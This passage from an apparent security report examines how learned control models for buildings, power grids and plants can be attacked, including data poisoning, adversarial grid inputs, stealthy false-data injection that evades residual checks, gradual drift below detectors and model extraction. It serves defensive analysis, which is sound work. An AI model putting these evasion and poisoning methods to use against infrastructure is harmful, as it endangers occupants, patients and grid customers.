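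The 11.2% saving comes from a test that penalised frequent changes of fan speed, and this penalty made the rival controllers use more energy. Without the penalty, Yang and colleagues' controller used 138.0 kWh, 7.6% less than the best rival's 149.3 kWh. A conventional planner with the same world model used 156.8 kWh, so the model's predictions alone did not produce the saving.

Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues compared their controller with a weak one, which was trained without a model. In the best runs, the weak controller cost more to operate than a simple rule that switched the heat pump on below 21.5 °C and off above it. Both learned controllers received perfect forecasts. The building model's temperature errors were roughly ten times larger for actions that the controller had not taken than for those it had. With ordinary errors that large, subtle tampering with the records would be hard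 to spot.

In Osaka, Deng and colleagues ran the two controllers for one day each, on consecutive days. The small difference in power use could be due to the weather.

The competition looks for a single controller that can run many different buildings with little setup. That would cut the cost of installation, but one bad update could then affect every building that uses it. (The next section covers what happens to a power grid when many buildings switch at once.)

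### Why buildings are exposed

Many buildings use BACnet, a common language that dates from the late 1980s and was designed to let equipment from different manufacturers work together. Its uses include heating, ventilation, lighting, door access and fire detection, according to *CASE* by DIVD, a Dutch group that reports security flaws. Umbelino (2026), in *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, explains that BACnet traditionally has no authentication, so a device cannot tell a forged message from a real one. A secure version exists, but in practice it needs new network hardware and someone to manage digital certificates. Industrial controllers can stay in service for 20 to 30 years, so an insecure one installed this year may still be running in the 2050s.

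An intruder who can reach a controller cannot always control the equipment. *Security and Human-Centered Assessment of BACnet-Controlled DALI Infrastructure* (2026) examined a teaching testbed in which a lighting controller supported both reading and writing values. Whether a written value takes effect depends on permissions, the priority of other commands and the building's automatic rules.

Contractors often maintain these systems from a distance, and the supplier of a world model may want the same access. DIVD advises owners to give contractors a VPN and keep the controllers themselves off the public internet. This removes the easiest route in, but an intruder who steals a contractor's VPN password can still get through. Links to office networks are another old problem. Holmberg, in *BACnet Wide Area Network Security Threat Assessment*, an early NIST report, already covered threats that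 arrive through them. (A later section deals with separating the networks.)

Umbelino counted about 180,000 internet addresses a month in 2025 that responded using one of 15 industrial or building protocols. The number had stopped growing for the 13 protocols tracked since 2024. Building equipment makes up much of the total in some countries. Censys found more than 40,000 internet-connected control devices in the United States, over half of them linked to building protocols, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Research Report*.

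TrendAI's *An Invisible Attack Surface* reports 6,300 exposed devices, 58% of them using BACnet, within a kilometre of 1,063 US data centres. The device locations are unreliable because internet providers often register whole blocks of addresses to a city centre, so a device that appears to be beside a data centre could be in an office across town. This also weakens TrendAI's finding that exposure is more common around newer data centres.

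Another widely reported figure comes from the security company Claroty, which studied almost 500,000 building devices at more than 500 organisations. *Three-quarters of building systems exposed to cyber risks* (Mitchell, 2025) reports it as a share of building systems, while TechNadu's *Widespread Building Management System Flaws Exposed* reports it as the share of organisations whose building systems have flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The second reading is much less alarming, because an organisation would count even if only one of its thousands of devices were flawed. Most of these figures come from companies that sell security products, and an attacker couldn't necessarily control an exposed device.

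### Two real attacks

In September 2023, ransomware hit the casino and hotel company MGM Resorts. The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Cyber-Physical Impact Modeling Webinar Overview* (2023) describes how the attackers used phone calls and text messages to trick people into sharing their credentials. The attack affected lifts, digital room keys and slot machines, caused 10 days of downtime and cost $80 million. Such equipment can fail when the office systems it relies on go down, so the attackers did not need to control a lift or a lock to cause this disruption.

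The other case more closely resembles the harm a corrupted building model could do. According to Umbelino, Jordan's national cybersecurity centre confirmed in March 2026 that it had stopped an attack on the country's wheat silos, which it attributed to Iran. The attackers had tried to change the temperature controls and spoil the national reserve. Such damage builds up slowly while the equipment appears to work normally.

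Both accounts show that attackers target building controls and the systems around them, but neither involves a world model, so they do not show how one would change the outcome.

### Attacks on learned heating in ten homes

Researchers have also attacked a learned heating control in real homes, with the residents' consent. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (McAreavey, Liu and colleagues, 2024) followed 18 participants in 10 households, each with one smart radiator valve, for seven weeks in early 2023.

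This is earlier work on a much simpler model. It learned how warm the household wanted a room at a given energy price, and it did not predict how the room would respond. By the definition used here it was a policy and not a world model. Before learning anything, it followed the rule

target temperature = 22 − 0.245 × price

with the price in pence per kilowatt-hour. At the average price of 12.5 pence, the target was about 19 °C. Each time a resident changed the temperature, the model adjusted its rule.

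The researchers attacked each household six times, twice in each of three ways.

| Attack | What the researchers changed | How long the effect lasted | Remedy | How easy it was to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open poisoning | Entered 40 false settings of 7.5 or 10 °C in 20 minutes | Until someone reset the model | Reset | Easiest |
| Hidden poisoning | Entered the same settings over an hour and hid them from the log | Until someone reset the model | Reset | Harder |
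| False prices | Tripled the price for five hours | Until the true price returned | Manual mode, and a call to the provider | Hardest |

Under the starting rule, a false price of 37.5 pence instead of 12.5 pence would lower the target temperature from 19 °C to about 13 °C, even if nobody had tampered with the model.

Poisoning was harder to undo. Under the study's published settings, 40 false entries at that same price would lower a new model's target to about 9 °C. If a resident then turned the heating back up to 19 °C, the model's target would rise by only about 0.2 degrees, because that one entry would be set against 40 false ones. A reset clears the false entries but also leaves the model with little data, so the next false entry could lower the target to about 15 °C. Resetting during an attack therefore led to reinfection, and residents had to wait until the false entries stopped before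 resetting the model.

Participants noticed cold rooms, a buzzing valve and, above all, log entries they had not made. Some relied only on the log, which could not show the hidden entries. One participant, Debora, caught a hidden attack because a gauge showing the model's sensitivity to price looked wrong. False prices were harder to recognise because the model responded correctly to the price it received. Another participant, Simone, worked this out from the chart of price against temperature. Debora noticed something odd during a price attack but dismissed it.

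Ordinary households would probably notice less than these participants, who had seen a demonstration, knew that attacks were coming and could earn £10 for each one they diagnosed. Almost all of them also had a university-level education. However, the attacks affected only one radiator and the prices were not the ones participants really paid, so they had less reason to care. Repeated resets also led one participant to give up teaching the model, because another attack might undo the work.

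### What occupancy data reveal

A building model can save energy by using data on when rooms are empty. In the Hebei office, ceiling cameras recorded how many people were in each zone. The simulator built from those records also accounted for whether people were sitting, standing or walking. The resulting controller started cooling a room before people arrived and switched the fan off when they left.

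A burglar could use the same records to learn when the building is empty, and a manager could use them to check how long someone was away from their desk. Removing names does not solve this, because a count of one in a private office can identify its occupant. A camera that works out the count itself and deletes the image would reveal less, but the log of counts would still show people's routines.

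Owners can also ask whether the model needs occupancy data. Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues gave their controller the time, the room temperature, the outdoor temperature and the electricity price, but no information about who was in the building. This controller may miss savings in a building with irregular hours, but it has no camera feed for an intruder to steal or forge.

### An office, a hospital and a data centre

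The same false command can be a nuisance in one building and an emergency in another.

| Building | Discomfort and cost | More serious harm | What can limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Hot, cold or stuffy rooms, higher bills | People locked in or out | Local thermostats, windows, doors that always open from the inside |
| Hospital | Uncomfortable wards, postponed operations | Wrong temperature, humidity or air pressure around vulnerable patients | Separate pressure alarms, hand-operated dampers, staff who can move patients |
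| Data centre | Higher bills, equipment that wears out early | Servers overheat and shut down | Cooling units with their own controls, automatic server shutdown |

TechNadu reports that losing the ventilation system in a hospital can disrupt the temperature and humidity of operating rooms and intensive care. Hospitals also keep isolation rooms for infectious patients at a lower pressure than the corridor, so that air flows in. If a false command reverses the pressure difference, contaminated air leaks out, even though the room's temperature may stay normal. A model that predicts only temperature and energy would not detect the leak, so the room needs a pressure gauge and an alarm that work without the model.

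Data centres have less time than offices to respond to a cooling failure. TrendAI notes that servers can overheat within minutes. In a room with 400 cubic metres of air, 100 kilowatts of servers would warm the air by about 12 degrees a minute if the air absorbed all the heat. In an office of the same size, 2 kilowatts from people and computers would warm it by a quarter of a degree a minute. Walls and equipment absorb some of the heat and slow the warming in both rooms, but someone in the office would still have far more time to notice.

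Local thermostats help in all three buildings if they keep working when the central system fails. But they also follow false targets, so they need limits that the central system cannot change. The valves in the home study accepted any target from 7 to 30 °C, a range wide enough to make a room very uncomfortable. An office thermostat that accepted only 18 to 25 °C would prevent most of this discomfort, although it could not cool a room once the chiller had stopped.

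Manual control depends on having someone nearby who knows how to use it. A hospital has staff at all hours, but an office may stand empty all weekend, and a technician an hour away cannot save an overheating server room. Manual control also doesn't help when nobody knows whether the fire alarms still work. Lucian Niemeyer, who heads the non-profit Building Cyber Security, told the National Institute of Building Sciences' webinar that even a suspicion of compromised fire controls means evacuating the building. An evacuated office loses a day's work, but moving intensive-care patients can itself put lives at risk.

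## Electricity grids

Supply and demand on a power grid have to match from second to second, so operators keep recalculating what the grid is doing, what would happen if a line failed and which generators should run. Learned models can do some of these calculations much faster than conventional software, but researchers have shown in simulation that certain inputs make them badly wrong. The people who attacked Polish energy sites in December 2025 exploited weak logins on ordinary control equipment rather than an AI model.

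### What learned grid models calculate

Sadric, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Machine Learning*, surveyed 792 papers on models that treat a grid as a network of buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The table shows four of these models' tasks.

| Task | Question | Conventional method | Attraction of a learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power flow | What voltages and line flows follow from this generation and demand? | Solve the physical equations by repeated approximation | Speed, when thousands or millions of cases need checking |
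| State estimation | What is the grid doing now, given noisy and missing readings? | Find the state that best fits the readings | Better estimates where sensors are sparse |
| Stability prediction | Will the generators stay in step after a fault? | Simulate the seconds after the fault | Fast screening of many possible faults |
| Control | Which generators, switches or voltage settings should change? | Optimisation and fixed rules | Fast decisions, though without a guarantee that they respect every limit |

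Most of these models are not world models. A power-flow model calculates the grid's state at a single moment, and a state estimator estimates its current state. Stability models are closer to world models because they predict how the grid changes after a disturbance.

In *Predicting Power-System Dynamic Trajectories with Foundation Models*, Li, Mai and colleagues (2026) present LASS-ODE-Power, a model that predicts the rest of a frequency or voltage curve from its first part. They trained it on more than 40 GB of data from many kinds of dynamic system, then fine-tuned it on about 1 GB of simulated grid data. In one test, they raised or lowered demand on a simulated 39-bus grid and compared the model with three general forecasting models. The table gives each model's mean squared error in hundredths; lower is better.

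| Bus | In the fine-tuning data? | Rising frequency | Best rival | Falling frequency | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Yes | 0.09 | 21.60 | 0.70 | 3.69 |
| 31 | No | 0.12 | 26.29 | 3.37 | 5.00 |
| 32 | No | 0.14 | 24.38 | 2.55 | 4.67 |
| 33 | No | 0.37 | 8.40 | 3.48 | 4.80 |

The model's errors were 8 to 28 times larger when frequency fell than when it rose, and its lead over the best rival was much smaller. This matters because a fall in frequency can force a grid to disconnect customers. The three unfamiliar buses also belong to the same grid as the familiar one, so the test is weak evidence of how the model would perform on other grids.

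*Extending Grid Foundation Models for Phasor-Domain Dynamic Simulation* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces DynGridFM, which is more like a world model. A phasor-domain simulation tracks the size and timing of the alternating voltage, not every wave. DynGridFM takes a description of a grid, its starting state and a disturbance such as a short circuit, and predicts the next ten seconds in latent states. However, the disturbances are faults and changes in demand, not actions for a planner to choose between.

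DynGridFM was trained on nine simulated grids and tested on a tenth, with 48 generators and 140 buses. Its median normalised error, where 0 is perfect, ranged from 0.0007 to 0.010 on the nine training grids. On the new grid it was 0.064, even after fine-tuning on 400 simulated disturbances. The model ran about 900 to 1,200 times faster than a conventional simulator, but it ran on a graphics card while the simulator used one processor core.

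The training data may also under-represent the conditions in which a grid is most fragile. The conventional power-flow calculation failed for 26% of the scenarios the researchers generated, mostly at high demand, and they replaced these with others. They also built the model so that its latent state always settles over time, but a grid does not settle when its generators are falling out of step. The model's accuracy on unstable cases therefore needs separate testing.

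### Whether operators let these models act

There is no good evidence that any grid operator uses such a model in closed loop. Sadric and colleagues report that learned models already support forecasting, monitoring and decisions on real grids, but that deployment is limited. Control by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, remains largely at the proof-of-concept stage. The published tests of LASS-ODE-Power and DynGridFM are all simulations. However, operators publish little about their control-room software, so some closed-loop use may have gone unreported.

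Grid operators are more likely to start by using world models to advise staff. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, reported in 2020 that it repeated its voltage-stability study about every 6 minutes and its study of whether generators would stay in step about every 15 minutes. LASS-ODE-Power predicted 64 curves in 0.38 seconds, so staff could use it to examine many more possible faults in each cycle. Staff would still decide what to do, but they would have little time to check a surprising prediction.

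### Permitted settings that produce wrong voltages

Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, searched for inputs that make a learned power-flow model fail. The target was CANOS-PF, a network with about 7.5 million parameters, running on a standard 14-bus test grid. For an input x, the search looked for the largest gap between the network's answer and the solution of the physical equations:

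maximise y_network(x) − y_physics(x), with L ≤ x ≤ U

Here y is one chosen output, such as the voltage at a bus, and L and U are the test grid's limits on each input. Parker also searched for the largest gap in the other direction. Customer demand and the voltage at the reference bus stayed fixed. The search could change only the power and voltage settings at buses that regulate their own voltage, such as those with generators.

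The network's worst voltage error was 0.08 per unit, or 8% of the normal voltage. Its worst error in reactive power, the part of the flow that supports voltage without delivering energy, was 3.7 per unit. That is 370 megavars on this grid's usual scale, a larger figure than the 259 megawatts that all its customers draw. A simple plausibility check should catch an error of that size.

Parker's second search gave more worrying results. It started from ordinary training examples and looked for the smallest change that would make the network predict an acceptable voltage of at least 0.94 when the true voltage was 0.90 or lower. It succeeded in 64 of 90 attempts, most of which required changing only one or two settings. In the easiest case, moving one voltage setting by 0.04 was enough. The other 26 cases may not be safe either, because the search method can miss solutions.

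All these inputs were permitted operating points, so the errors did not depend on forged readings. A planner searching for the cheapest settings could reach one without an attacker, since planners tend to select options that look good because of model errors. An attacker would need some way to influence the settings, and one who can already change generator settings directly would gain less from causing the error. Parker suggests training on more examples near the lower voltage limit, where many of the failures occurred.

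Several other things would also have to happen before a wrong voltage on a screen led to a blackout. A person or program would have to act on it. The true voltage would then have to fall without the meters at that bus showing it, and without a conventional calculation, which is quick for a single case, contradicting the neural network. Even then, a voltage of 0.90 at one bus is a fault to correct, not a collapse. Parker tested none of these later steps, and the 14-bus grid is tiny compared with a national one.

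### Forged readings that agree with one another

Grid operators have long checked for bad readings by comparing them with each other. Suppose the readings z depend on the grid's state x through

z = Hx + e

where H describes how the state affects each meter and e is measurement noise. If all meters are equally accurate, the least-squares estimate of the state is

x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz

The software then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the actual readings and those expected from the estimate. A large residual means at least one reading is probably wrong.

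In 2009, Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed how to defeat this check, in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*. The attacker chooses an error c and adds a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate moves by c and the residual stays exactly the same.

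For example, the state might be a single number, x = 1, measured by three meters with H = (1, 1, 2). The third meter normally shows twice as much as the others, and the estimate of x is (z₁ + z₂ + 2z₃)/6. With a little noise, the meters read 1.02, 0.98 and 2.00. To shift the estimate by c = 0.1, the attacker adds (0.1, 0.1, 0.2) to the readings.

| What the attacker does | Readings | Estimate | Size of residual |
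|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.02, 0.98, 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.028 |
| Adds Hc | 1.12, 1.08, 2.20 | 1.10 | 0.028 |
| Changes only the third meter | 1.02, 0.98, 2.20 | 1.07 | 0.119 |
| Wrongly believes that H = (1, 1, 1) | 1.12, 1.08, 2.10 | 1.07 | 0.064 |

An alarm set at 0.05 would catch the last two attacks but miss the one in the second row. To succeed, that attacker had to control all three meters and know H, which on a real grid depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties.

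*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this knowledge matters. On a simulated 14-bus grid, a detector based on residuals caught 99% of crude changes to readings but only 7% of attacks of the form Hc, about the same as its false alarm rate. An attacker with partial knowledge was the easiest to detect, because the false readings were large but inconsistent. The equation above is an approximation, and when attackers used it against the more accurate model that operators run, they avoided the alarm only if they knew roughly half or more of the grid's layout.

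An attacker with complete knowledge can fool the accurate model too. Hoque and colleagues shifted one estimated voltage angle by 4 degrees without setting off the usual alarms. (Differences in angle between buses drive the flow of power, so a false angle implies false line flows.)

They then tried two tests that use more than a single set of readings. One checks for unexpected changes over time, and the other checks whether the estimated state fits the patterns of normal operation. The table shows how often each test detected an attacker who introduced the error gradually on a simulated 118-bus grid.

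| Error added per step | Test of changes over time | Test of normal patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50° | 100% | 100% |
| 0.10° | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05° | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 14% | 48% |

A patient attacker therefore still has a fair chance. The second test also has a known weakness, because someone who alters many buses together can imitate a normal pattern.

Monitoring network traffic offers limited protection. On recordings of real control messages, a detector that used only the messages' type, size and timing caught 98% of attacks that blocked reports but only 11% of those that changed a reported value. It also raised about six false alarms per eight-hour shift.

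A forged estimate would also give a learned stability model a false starting point, but there are no published tests of LASS-ODE-Power or DynGridFM against forged readings.

### Poisoned forecasts and prices

Some learned grid tools depend on data from outside the grid, which may be easier to alter than a substation's meters. *Data Poisoning* (Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) reviews attacks on demand forecasts that use an online weather service. A temperature error of even one degree can cause a large error in the demand forecast. If the forecast is too high, the operator pays for generators it doesn't need. If it is too low, there may not be enough power, and some customers may lose supply.

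That attack happens while the forecasting model is running. Other researchers poisoned the training data by altering past temperatures, past demand or both. The forecasts got worse even when a detector was checking the data. In another study, false training data disrupted a model that sets electricity prices. Depending on the attack, the model stopped learning, lost money or raised peak demand. Researchers have also poisoned tools that detect electricity theft or forged readings, which could hide a second attack.

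Companies can train a shared model through federated learning, in which each participant trains on its own data and sends only the resulting model changes to a central server. One poisoned participant has limited influence, but an attacker has more participants to choose from. Agah and colleagues found far less research on poisoned grid data than on attacks at run time, because most researchers assume that training is secure.

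### Switching many devices at once

An attacker who controls enough equipment can disturb a grid without touching its control room. When demand suddenly exceeds supply, the missing energy comes at first from the spinning generators, which slow down, and the grid's frequency falls with them. Before any reserve responds, the frequency changes at a rate of

rate = −f₀ΔP / 2E

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the sudden shortfall and E is the energy stored in the spinning machines.

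An attacker who switched on 100,000 car chargers at 10 kilowatts each, or made 10,000 large buildings each draw an extra 100 kilowatts, would add 1 gigawatt of demand. On an isolated 50-hertz grid with 100 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, the frequency would start to fall by 0.25 hertz per second. If nothing responded, it would take about four seconds to reach 49 hertz, where European grids begin to disconnect customers automatically. On a large interconnected grid with 1,500 gigawatt-seconds, the same fall would take a minute, which gives reserves far more time to act.

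Switching off 1 gigawatt of solar inverters, the devices that connect panels to the grid, has the same effect as adding 1 gigawatt of demand. As inverters replace spinning generators, the grid also has less stored energy and becomes easier to disturb. Operators may not know exactly how inverters will react, since manufacturers often keep the controls secret. Kwon, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Informed Learning of Proprietary Inverter Models for Grid Dynamic Studies*, trained a model to imitate such an inverter using data on its behaviour. The model's typical errors were 0.004 per unit in voltage and 0.0022 hertz in frequency, but the inverter was itself simulated and the tests covered only sudden changes in demand.

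In *BlackIoT* (2018), Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and Vincent Poor simulated attacks through hacked air conditioners and heaters. In their most striking result, a 1% rise in demand on a model of the Polish grid at its 2008 summer peak caused 263 lines to fail and cut off 86% of demand. They estimated that raising demand by this much would take about 210,000 air conditioners.

Demand on a working grid often changes by more than 1% within an hour without such a collapse, so the result probably depends on lines that were already close to their limits in that model. In *Not Everything Is Dark and Gloomy* (2019), Bing Huang, Alvaro Cardenas and Ross Baldick questioned another assumption. They simulated a North American grid with more than 5,000 buses and included the equipment that protects it. Attacks on demand could split the grid into parts and force it to disconnect some customers, but the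 protections prevented a complete blackout in a wide range of cases.

The attacker's control over the devices is also uncertain. A charger can add demand only while a car is plugged in and not already charging. Many air conditioners wait a few minutes before restarting, so an attacker cannot switch them on and off rapidly. The hacked devices must be on the same grid and respond within seconds of each other.

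One bad update to a widely used building controller could make many buildings shift their electricity use at the same time. Forged electricity prices might do the same without an attacker breaking into any building's systems, because each building's planner would move heating or cooling into the same falsely cheap hour. Differences between the buildings would spread out the response, but nobody has measured by how much.

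### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during cold and snowy weather, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant serving almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only aim was destruction.

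Each farm had a remote-access gateway that was exposed to the internet and did not require two-factor authentication. Investigators could not establish exactly how the attackers got in, because the attackers had reset the gateways and erased the records. Companies in the industry often reuse passwords across sites, so one stolen password may have given access to several sites. Many devices behind the gateways still had their default passwords.

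The attackers then damaged the controllers that let grid companies monitor and operate the farms' substations, in most cases by loading corrupted software. Some of these controllers could have checked the software's digital signature, but nobody had switched the feature on. The grid companies lost contact with the farms, which kept generating electricity. CERT Polska says the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation, but losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at that time.

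The attackers had been stealing information from the large heat and power plant for months. They tried to wipe its computers, but security software blocked the attempt.

A second, smaller plant did stop. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers reached it from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that a grid company used to communicate with both sites. The network allowed devices at one customer's site to contact devices at another's. At about 7 a.m., the attackers stopped several controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment.

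Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups while the attackers were still in the network. The outage was short, and none of the plant's customers lost heat or electricity. Because maintenance was under way, the company at first blamed a contractor's mistake. The investigation took more than three months, partly because resetting the controllers had erased their records. A plant that trains a model on its own past data could easily have labelled the data from that morning as an ordinary fault.

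Investigators disagree about who was responsible. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska blames a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos name a different group with moderate confidence. Marcin Dudek, the head of CERT Polska, said in an interview carried by SecurityWeek that he knew of no other destructive cyberattack on the energy sector in a NATO or EU country. Outside those countries, Hoque and colleagues cite the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's grid, which did cause power cuts.

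### What still prevents a blackout

Grids have several layers of protection, most of them designed for storms, broken equipment and human error.

| Protection | What it does | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | Detect a fault from local measurements and disconnect the line or machine | An attacker changes their settings or disables them |
| Reserves | Raise or lower generation when the frequency moves | The sudden change is larger than the reserve |
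| Automatic disconnection | Cuts off some customers to save the rest of the grid | The frequency falls too fast, or too little demand is connected to the relays |
| Contingency planning | Keeps enough spare capacity to survive a failure | The plan relies on a false estimate or a faulty model |
| Operators | Change settings, switch to manual control and restore equipment | Screens show false data, or no saved programs exist |

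The first three can work without a learned model or a central computer, so a bad prediction does not switch them off, but an intruder might. In two cases in Poland, attackers deleted files from protective relays, which shut down and would not restart.

Reserves have to match the largest loss that operators expect. Operators in continental Europe jointly keep about 3 gigawatts ready to respond to a change in frequency. That would cover the 1-gigawatt attack in the example above, provided the lines could carry the extra power and no large power station failed at the same time.

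Contingency planning is more exposed to errors in a learned model. The usual rule, called N-1, requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single important component. Suppose two lines supply a town, and each can carry 100 megawatts. If the town needs 90 megawatts, either line can supply it alone. If a model predicts 90 but the real demand is 120, each line carries 60 and nothing looks wrong. When a storm brings down one line, the other has to carry 120, so its relay disconnects it to prevent damage, as intended, and the town loses power.

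A learned model can check this rule up to 1,000 times faster than conventional optimisation, according to one study that Sadric and colleagues cite. However, a mistake can leave the grid without its margin for hours before anything fails. Rechecking the cases closest to the limit with a conventional solver would reveal some of these mistakes, but not if both calculations started from the same forged readings.

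The N-1 rule also covers only one failure at a time, but the attackers in Poland hit 30 farms in a day. The grid was safe because the farms were small relative to the whole system. The second heat and power plant recovered because its staff had saved copies of the controllers' programs. An attack on fewer but larger sites, on a day when the grid was already short of power, would leave operators with much less spare capacity.

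## How a model of a plant can help an attacker

Breaking into a control network is often easier than causing a specific physical effect, because an intruder who can send commands still has to know which ones would damage the equipment. Tran argues that acquiring this knowledge has required specialist expertise and, in some cases, years of work by a state. A world model trained on industrial data could supply part of that knowledge, particularly in industries whose physics is well understood. Tran offers no experiment to support this, but past attacks and tests give some idea of how much such a model would help.

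### Access and process knowledge

In *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*, Green, Krotofil and Abbasi (2017) used a small test plant to work out what an attacker would need to know to overfill a tank without the operators noticing. They call this kind of knowledge "process comprehension". The controllers' programs, the operators' screens and the stored process data each held only part of it.

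A program copied from an engineer's computer could include notes on what each valve did, but a copy taken from the controller itself might have no notes or names, which made it extremely difficult to interpret. Green and colleagues concluded that an attacker without detailed knowledge would probably cause only obvious disruption.

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) makes the same argument from recent cases. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder changed valve settings so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded the refrigeration compressors and destroyed them. By contrast, ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, deleted itself before doing any damage. However, ZionSiphon failed because of a programming error, which weakens the comparison because the error is little evidence of how well its developers understood water treatment.

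In a third case, Fast16, sabotage software with core parts dating from 2005, secretly altered the results of engineering simulations. It interfered only with particular calculations, including some relevant to nuclear weapons, so its developers must have understood the subject well. The simulators were conventional software, but the case is a precedent for corrupting predictions that engineers rely on.

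### The Triton attack

In 2017, attackers planted malware called Triton in the safety controllers of Petro Rabigh, a Saudi refinery. Safety controllers are separate from a plant's ordinary controls and shut equipment down when conditions become dangerous. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment alleging that the attackers designed Triton to disable this protection while the system appeared to work normally.

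To cause an explosion this way, an attacker would have to reach the safety controllers, alter them without triggering their internal checks, and then push the refinery into a dangerous state. A world model of the refinery would help mainly with the last step.

The incident responders Miller, Brubaker and colleagues (2019) report in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* that the attackers spent almost a year in the network before they reached the computer that programs the safety controllers. The attackers also gained access to the refinery's main control system, but did not use it to study how the plant worked.

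Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) describes how the Triton malware unintentionally stopped the refinery twice in 2017. On 2 June, it shut down one safety controller. Engineers blamed a mechanical fault and restarted the refinery a week later. On 4 August, six controllers shut down after the code in their redundant processors failed a consistency check. The refinery stopped for 10 days and lost about $938,000 in revenue, but the attack caused no physical damage.

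Even a perfect model of the refinery's temperatures and pressures would not have prevented that mistake, because the problem was in the controllers' software. Nobody knows how the attackers planned to cause damage afterwards. McAfee's *Triton Malware Spearheads Latest Attacks on Industrial Systems* notes that investigators never recovered the final part of the malware. The security blogger samvartaka (2018) says writing that part is "typically neither easy nor scalable". Triton is therefore good evidence that safety controllers are hard to reach and alter, but weak evidence that a lack of process knowledge stopped the attack.

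### Three ways to get a model

An attacker could steal the operator's own model, reconstruct it by sending it queries, or use a general model trained on other plants.

| Route | What the attacker learns | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | How this plant responds under the conditions in its data | Which command address operates which valve, and how the plant behaves in rare conditions |
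| Repeated queries | Roughly how this plant responds in the range tested | The same, plus accuracy outside that range |
| General model | How this type of plant usually responds | This site's layout, settings and worn or modified equipment |

An attacker who stole the model could try out thousands of actions on their own computer without alerting the plant. They would also have white-box access to the model's internals, which would let them calculate adversarial inputs. But the model's inputs may be unlabelled columns of numbers. An attacker who couldn't tell which column was the boiler pressure would face the same difficulty as with an unlabelled control program.

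An attacker might be able to steal the model without entering the plant's network. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, reports that attackers increasingly target engineering firms and other suppliers, which often hold detailed documentation on many plants. A supplier of world models could be an equally attractive target.

An attacker can reconstruct a simple model with very few queries. Suppose the attacker can query the room model from the first section. If the room starts 1 degree too warm with the equipment off, the model predicts a deviation of 0.9 degrees at the next step. If the room starts on target with a heating push of 1, the model predicts a deviation of 1 degree. Those two answers reveal the whole rule, d(k+1) = 0.9 d(k) + u(k). Reconstructing a linear model with n state variables and m controls takes n + m queries with exact answers, because each query can isolate the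 effect of one state variable or control. A neural world model would take far more queries, and the copy would be approximate.

An attacker who sees only the planner's chosen actions learns less. Let a be the share of the room's excess warmth that remains after one step, and w the weight on energy use. With a free choice of u, the planner minimises (a d + u)² + w u², which gives

u = −a d / (1 + w)

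With a = 0.9 and w = 0.5, the planner chooses u = −0.6 d. It would choose exactly the same actions in a room with a = 0.6 and no energy penalty (w = 0). The attacker can therefore copy the controller, but can't learn from it how the room behaves without also knowing the energy weight w.

Researchers have copied controllers in this way in published experiments. In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, Chen, Guo and Zhang (2020) worked out from a policy's actions which type of algorithm had trained it, then trained a copy to imitate it. The copy made adversarial attacks on the original more successful. *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers* (2023) describes a method that uses information about the controller's design goals to prepare a set of candidates, then uses a small number of observed actions to pick the candidates closest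 to the controller.

Both experiments copied policies, so they are evidence that an attacker could predict what a controller will do, but not that an attacker could recover a model of the plant's dynamics. An attacker who has stolen the plant's records might find it easier to train a new dynamics model than to extract the operator's.

An attacker does not have to steal a general model, but it may not suit the target. The grid model DynGridFM was much less accurate on an unfamiliar simulated grid than on the grids it had trained on. In Osaka, however, Deng and colleagues successfully heated two rooms by combining predictions from models of other rooms. General models may therefore be more useful against simple equipment that is similar from site to site than against a refinery. Tran also points out that no amount of computing power can replace operating data from a particular jet engine or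 chemical plant.

### Where a copied model misleads its user

Green and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to learn the process again for each site, because even two water treatment works differ in scale, equipment and configuration. How much these differences matter depends on the attacker's goal.

Suppose the example room is at its target temperature when the attacker forces the heating to add 1.8 degrees at every step. The attacker's model comes from a better-insulated room, where 95% of the excess warmth remains after each step instead of 90%.

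| Question | Attacker's model | Real room |
|---|---|---|
| Steps until the room is at least 10 degrees too warm | 7 | 8 |
| Excess warmth if the heating stays on | 36 degrees | 18 degrees |

The model is accurate enough for someone who only wants to make the room unbearable, but it would badly mislead someone who needs to know whether a machine in the room will eventually overheat.

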